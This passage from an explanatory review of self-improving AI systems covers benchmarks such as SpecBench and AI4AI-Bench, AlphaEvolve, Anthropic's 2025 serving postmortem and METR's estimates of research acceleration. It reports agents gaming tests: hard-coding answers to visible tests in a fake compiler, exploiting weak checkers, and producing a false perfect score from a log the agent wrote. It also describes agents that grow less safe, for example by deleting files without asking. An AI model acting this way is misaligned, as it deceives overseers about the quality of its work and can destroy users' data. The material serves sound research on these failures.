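The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The evolved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. It suggests that the evolved agent was not far worse at the job. The Hyperagents result does not directly contradict this, because it compared evolved meta agents with a very simple one, while AIDE² was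 compared with the product of two years of engineering.

### Visible tests in large programs

AIDE² judged its agents by hidden scores, but most users of coding agents only check whether the tests pass. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), also from Weco AI, measured how misleading that check can be. Their 30 tasks range from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents in these experiments write other software and do not modify themselves.

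Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. In a database, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test does both in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

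where each $s$ is the share of tests passed.

Almost every system passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points between visible and hidden scores with each of three search methods. More capable models had smaller gaps, but all had some gap. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000 lines, which means at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

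Giving agents more time to search did not solve the problem, and the worst gaps often grew. An agent that keeps adding fixes for individual tests can score better without making the parts work together. One supposed compiler consisted of 2,900 lines of code that looked up stored answers to the visible tests.

That compiler is plainly a case of cheating, but many gaps probably have other causes. A programmer who tests each feature separately can also miss a conflict between two of them. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, whatever the reason. The effect on selection in a self-improving system is also the same either way, because an outer loop that relied on the visible tests would have selected the fake compiler over a real one with a few bugs.

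### Whether agents change how models learn

The Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AIDE² do not change the weights of the language model. To change how the model itself learns, an agent would have to rewrite a training algorithm. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents do this for smaller models, using ten research projects that cover ten kinds of algorithm.

An agent gets four hours with one graphics processor to improve a project's code, and can check its progress with a quick approximate measure. The researchers then run the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and apply a final measure that the agent could not use. A score of 0.1 means that the new algorithm is as good as the original, and 1 is the best result possible. In between, the score is

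$$0.1+0.9\times\text{share of the remaining distance closed}$$

In one task, the agent has to remove weights from a language model while keeping its perplexity low. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. The original method gave a perplexity of 53.4, and the best submissions gave 13.0. Progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, so these submissions closed $(\ln 53.4-\ln 13.0)/\ln 53.4$, or about 36 per cent, of the distance to a perplexity of 1, which gives a score of 0.42.

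In August 2026, Chi and colleagues reported 290 attempts by six systems, each run at one or more levels of reasoning effort. The average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts did worse than the original algorithm. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250.

A language model then sorted the submissions by what they had changed. Of the 263 it could classify, 141 changed only how the training run was carried out, such as its length, its step size or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, such as the loss, the training signal or the update rule. These scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems changed the learning method more often, so the difference does not prove that those changes caused the higher scores.

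The effect of reasoning effort is easier to interpret because the researchers set it themselves. Between the lowest and highest levels, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8 to 64 per cent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents can therefore change the learning method when they are able to reason more, but the changes usually achieve only a little.

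Some of the highest scores came from changing the problem. One project used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles. The submissions with perfect scores instead generated many puzzles, computed the best move at each step, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This was allowed and produced a better model, but it did not improve the reinforcement learning algorithm, and it would not work for tasks where no program can compute the right answer.

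### Losing safe behaviour

An agent can become less safe even if its scores keep rising and nobody tries to mislead it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), covers agents that save and reuse memories, skills or rules. It reports that agents working on websites and in physical or simulated environments behaved less safely after gaining experience from harmless tasks.

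The survey explains that a behaviour can be safe where the agent learned it and unsafe elsewhere. Suppose a user lets an agent delete temporary files without asking. The agent finishes the job faster and saves the rule "delete old files without asking". In the next project, the old files may be the only copies. No step involves harmful information, and a speed test would favour saving the rule.

Chen and colleagues distinguish whether an update was useful from whether the agent has permission to use it more widely, which selection often treats as the same question. A high score shows only that the update was useful. In AIDE², a better grade is therefore little evidence about properties that the tasks did not measure. Reward hacking happened to fall, but Srikanth and colleagues did not report whether the evolved agents were any more careful with files, private data or permissions.

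One bad deletion is enough to prove that the agent has become less safe, but showing that it has recovered requires checking everything the saved rule influenced. Removing the rule from memory will not help if the agent has already copied it into a script. Chen and colleagues found few studies that traced such copies or retested agents after they had resumed learning.

### Why the results differ

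Some of the disagreement comes from what each system could change:

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | Hyperagents | AIDE², main run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools and memory of the working agent | Editable | Editable | Editable |
| Agent that makes the changes | Partly editable | Editable | Fixed |
| Rule for choosing which version to develop | Fixed | Fixed in the main runs | Fixed |
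| Evaluator | Fixed, but the agent wrote the log it read | Fixed | Fixed in principle, but a rewrite patched one scorer |
| Weights of the language model | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Hyperagents had the most freedom to change how they improved themselves, and showed the clearest evidence of doing so. This freedom affects reward hacking only if the agents can also change the evaluator or the information it uses. The false perfect score depended on a log inside the agent's code, but grades in the kernel tests did not depend on a comparable log.

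Hidden scores also explain part of AIDE²'s better record. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the public scores. A system that selected by public scores would have tended to accept them. In SpecBench, the search methods had access only to the visible tests, so nothing prevented them from developing programs that did well only on those tests.

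However, a hidden score becomes somewhat less useful each time it is used to choose which version survives. AIDE² used the same private tasks for all 99 proposals, and the outer-loop agent could read the grades. This can gradually favour agents that suit those tasks. Hiding a test also doesn't remove contaminated material from it, and *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that contaminated benchmarks can corrupt self-modifying coding agents.

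Chance affects all of these results, and repeated selection makes its effects larger. Suppose 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck. The second agent would beat the first with probability 1/2, the third would set a new record with probability 1/3, and so on. The expected number of accepted "improvements" would be

$$\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2$$

AIDE² accepted seven rewrites in its main run and two and four in the other two runs, but these counts alone are weak evidence of progress. If luck gave the grades a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of the 100 rewrites would appear about 0.025 better than average by luck alone. The gain in the main run was 0.075, three times as large, and the results on outside benchmarks are stronger evidence. But AIDE² may have accepted some of the seven rewrites by luck, because it has no equivalent of the statistical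 certificates that limit false acceptances.

A lucky result on a single task can also decide a comparison between systems. In AI4AI-Bench, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.288 at medium effort and 0.190 at the second-highest effort level. Nearly nine-tenths of this difference came from the puzzle task, where it scored 1.0 at medium effort and 0.144 at the higher level. Each task was attempted only once per level, so there is no way to tell whether more effort made the model perform worse.

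The same problem explains why the test of AIDE² as an improver was so inconclusive. Suppose the final grades of repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the evolved agent truly raises the average by 0.01. Detecting this reliably would take about 16 runs for each agent. At the speed of the main run, a 50-step run takes about four days, so doing all 32 runs one after another would take roughly 128 days.

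## What has been seen in real use

Some systems that have replaced their own algorithms already do work that people depend on. Nobody runs these systems to find their faults, so only a built-in check or an attentive user will catch them.

### Gravitational waves

When two black holes merge, the LIGO and Virgo detectors record a faint signal. Astronomers use it to infer about 15 numbers, including the masses, spins and distance. A conventional sampler can take a day per event. In *Real-time gravitational wave science with neural posterior estimation*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2021) replaced the sampler with DINGO, a network trained on simulated signals. On eight real events, DINGO's posteriors agreed closely with those of the standard software, and each took less than a minute to compute.

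Good agreement on eight events does not guarantee the ninth. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (2023), Dax, Green and colleagues therefore corrected the network's draws with importance weights, which they could do because this problem has a likelihood that software can compute. The weights $w_i$ of $n$ draws also show how good the network's proposal was, through the sample efficiency:

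$$\epsilon = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{n\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the network matches the posterior exactly, all the weights are equal and $\epsilon=1$. In the earlier example, where the network gave A a probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, $\epsilon$ is 0.84, so 1,000 corrected draws give about as much precision as 840 exact ones.

Across 42 mergers, the median sampling efficiency was about 10 per cent. That is enough for a good answer because drawing more values takes little time. An analyst who sees a much lower efficiency knows to draw more values or go back to a conventional sampler. But as with any importance weights, the efficiency can be high even when the network never proposes values from a region it should cover.

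The weights correct the network's errors, but they use the same likelihood as a conventional sampler and so make the same assumptions about noise. Real detectors also pick up glitches, which are short bursts of noise from the instruments or their surroundings. *Evidence for eccentricity in the population of binary black holes observed by LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA* (Gupte, Ramos-Buades and colleagues, 2024) used DINGO to search 57 events for non-circular orbits. In one event, GW200129, the evidence for such an orbit ranged from about 70:1 to about 56,000:1, depending on how the researchers handled a glitch. An analyst could not use a high sample efficiency to decide which of these figures to believe.

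### A faulty shortcut in Claude

The gravitational-wave analysis checks every result, but a company that serves a language model to millions of people usually tests the system before release and then samples its quality. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic described three faults in how it served its Claude models in August and September 2025 that such checks were not enough to catch.

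One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the answer. Only the third fault involved a replaced algorithm, in a step that picks out the most probable tokens.

To avoid nonsense, the software that runs Claude draws each token from only the most probable candidates, up to a total probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. This requires ranking the tokens, which is slow when the model is spread over many chips, so Anthropic had replaced the exact ranking on Google's TPU chips with an approximate one, called approximate top-k. Engineers wrote this approximation by hand, but it carries the same risk as a learned one, because its users rely on the errors falling where they do little harm.

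Anthropic expected the shortcut to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but a compiler bug sometimes made it drop the most probable one. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.9 and three wrong ones have probabilities of 0.06, 0.039, and 0.001. Dropping the least probable token changes almost nothing, but if the right token is dropped, the software will choose a wrong one every time.

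The fault had been hidden by an earlier repair:

1. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token when Claude was set to always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround.
2. They later traced the problem to arithmetic at two levels of precision. The model computed probabilities with 16 bits, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits. In the 16-bit format, 0.4000 and 0.4005 both round to about 0.4004, so one operation can see a tie where another sees a winner.
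3. In late August 2025, they deployed new code to fix this and removed the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been masking the bug in approximate top-k, which now began to affect answers.

The bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. It also depended on which operations ran before and after, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

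Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. They were also too noisy to detect faults that affected few requests. For example, the routing fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. If it had ruined half of those answers, the average score would have fallen by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.8 points on a 500-question test with a typical score of 80 per cent.

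Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did and began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The reports also seemed contradictory because three faults were causing different symptoms on different platforms. A routine change on 29 August sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour this affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

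Anthropic fixed the token-selection fault by returning to exact ranking, which had since become fast enough that the shortcut offered little benefit. It also introduced more sensitive tests and began planning continuous quality checks on the live system.

The postmortem gives unusually good evidence of the cause, because engineers reproduced the bug in a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The harm is harder to judge, because Anthropic published rates for the routing fault but not for this token-selection fault. It confirmed that the token-selection fault had affected Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same pattern. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, so it is unknown whether it ever made that model's answers worse, but they removed the new code as a precaution.

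Speculative sampling would not have prevented this, because the software mishandled the target model's probabilities after the model had computed them.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for improving programs, has changed code used to train Google's Gemini models. Language models propose edits to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further edits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe several of the system's uses inside Google in *AlphaEvolve*.

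In one case, AlphaEvolve replaced a rule that engineers had written for multiplying large matrices, which training does constantly. The software cuts each matrix into blocks that fit in a chip's fast memory, and the rule chooses a block size to suit the matrix. The evaluator timed candidate rules on half of a collection of realistic matrix shapes, and the researchers kept the other half to test the winner. The new rule made the operation 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1 per cent.

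The two figures differ because the operation is only a small part of training. A speed-up of 23 per cent reduces the operation's time by $1-1/1.23$, or about 19 per cent. For that to save 1 per cent of total training time, the operation must have taken about 5 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 per cent.

Changing the block size does not change what the program calculates, apart from rounding, so a bad rule would mainly waste time. AlphaEvolve made another operation, FlashAttention, about 32 per cent faster, but these changes carried more risk because they altered compiler-generated code directly. The researchers compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

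In both cases AlphaEvolve made training cheaper without changing the loss or the update rule, which people had written. The next Gemini model should therefore be about the same as it would have been, but trained slightly sooner or for less money. The optimizer's convergence theorems still apply, provided that the new code computes the right numbers.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) shows what can happen when the evaluator is weaker. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to dozens of mathematical problems and found that it sometimes exploited the program that checked its answers. Typically, the checker tested a condition only at a finite set of points. For example, if a function must never be negative but the checker tests only 1,000 points, the search can find a function that passes at all of them and is negative somewhere in between. This is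 reward hacking without access to the evaluator's code. The researchers noticed because they understood the problems well enough to recognise a fake solution.

### Code that Claude writes for its successors

At Anthropic, the replacement is less well defined because Claude writes code throughout the company. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

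The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It leaves out experimental scripts, and the remaining lines include some that other software generated automatically. Company leaders have estimated Claude's share of all code at 90 per cent or more. Neither number distinguishes code for learning algorithms from other code, such as website features, so they cannot show how often Claude changes a learning algorithm. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code that creates the next.

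Some of Anthropic's evidence concerns learning algorithms more directly. In April 2026, Claude-based agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. They proposed and ran all the experiments, using about $18,000 of computation. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, while two human researchers had closed 23 per cent in about a week. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

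Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 sped it up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. The company warns that these figures are not real-world training speed-ups, since they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent gain came from code that experts had already optimized for a real training run.

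People still review Claude's work, but they have become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than they can read it. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. That figure covers only bugs that caused an incident somebody noticed, and people wrote most of that code. A reviewer may do worse on code from a similar model, since both can miss the same kinds of mistakes.

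### How much faster research has become

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI systems, calculates from this increase that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

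METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computation and staffing. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measures the rate of model improvement instead of the amount of code.

The main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. This difference could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its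 models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, this means progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the investigators are confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change. However, they think other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

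Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent estimate because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) says Anthropic commissioned the assessment. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The redactions are the more serious limitation, because readers would need the missing evidence to judge the estimate, whoever paid for it.

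Doubling the rate of progress would require much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more training computation. Suppose algorithms used to supply 60 per cent of the growth and computation 40 per cent. If the contribution from computation stays the same, doubling the total means raising the contribution from algorithms from 0.6 to 1.6, a factor of about 2.7. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour would have to become about $2.7^2 \approx 7$ times as productive.

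Cotra estimates a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. However, Cotra's calculation starts from METR's estimate of the acceleration, so it cannot confirm that estimate, and METR has documented why staff reports are weak evidence.

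### Why a comparison group is hard to find

The obvious way to measure AI's effect is to randomly assign some tasks to be done without it, as METR has tried with software developers. METR reported in February 2026 that developers disliked working without AI, and that this affected which tasks they submitted to the study. If they hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the experiment will underestimate AI's effect. A fair comparison would be even harder inside a laboratory that depends on AI for most of its code.

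Surveys avoid that problem but depend on people's guesses. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers were asked how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, and the median answer was about 4 times. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

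The choice of cases can also reverse a result. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Someone who read only the first result could conclude that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

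Estimates also changed quickly. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

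### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats self-improvement as a risk to track and defines its risk levels partly by effects on research. A model reaches the "High" level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" is for AI to produce a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

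In September 2026, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to ABC News, the company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028. The research intern may save much or little time, depending on how long people spend specifying and checking its work. The announcement is therefore hard to compare with METR's figure for Anthropic, which measures the pace of progress without showing which tasks AI did.

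Success on well-defined tasks also does not show that a system can choose good tasks. Salvaggio cites a study in which agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents could build the software for the experiments but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again.

### The 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legal limits on how quickly AI may be used to improve AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also announced steps that Anthropic would take on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step.

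Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, points out in *AI* that the two-week wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes for the law. Häggström (2026) calls it wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The rule restricts only the new model, so research can continue with the previous one. Safeguards for learned optimizers reject a bad step whenever the check fails, but a waiting period ends on schedule. Whether it prevents anything depends on what people test during the wait and whether they extend it if they find a problem. The token-selection fault of 2025 took about two weeks to remove from all the models it might have affected, even though users were already complaining when the removal began.
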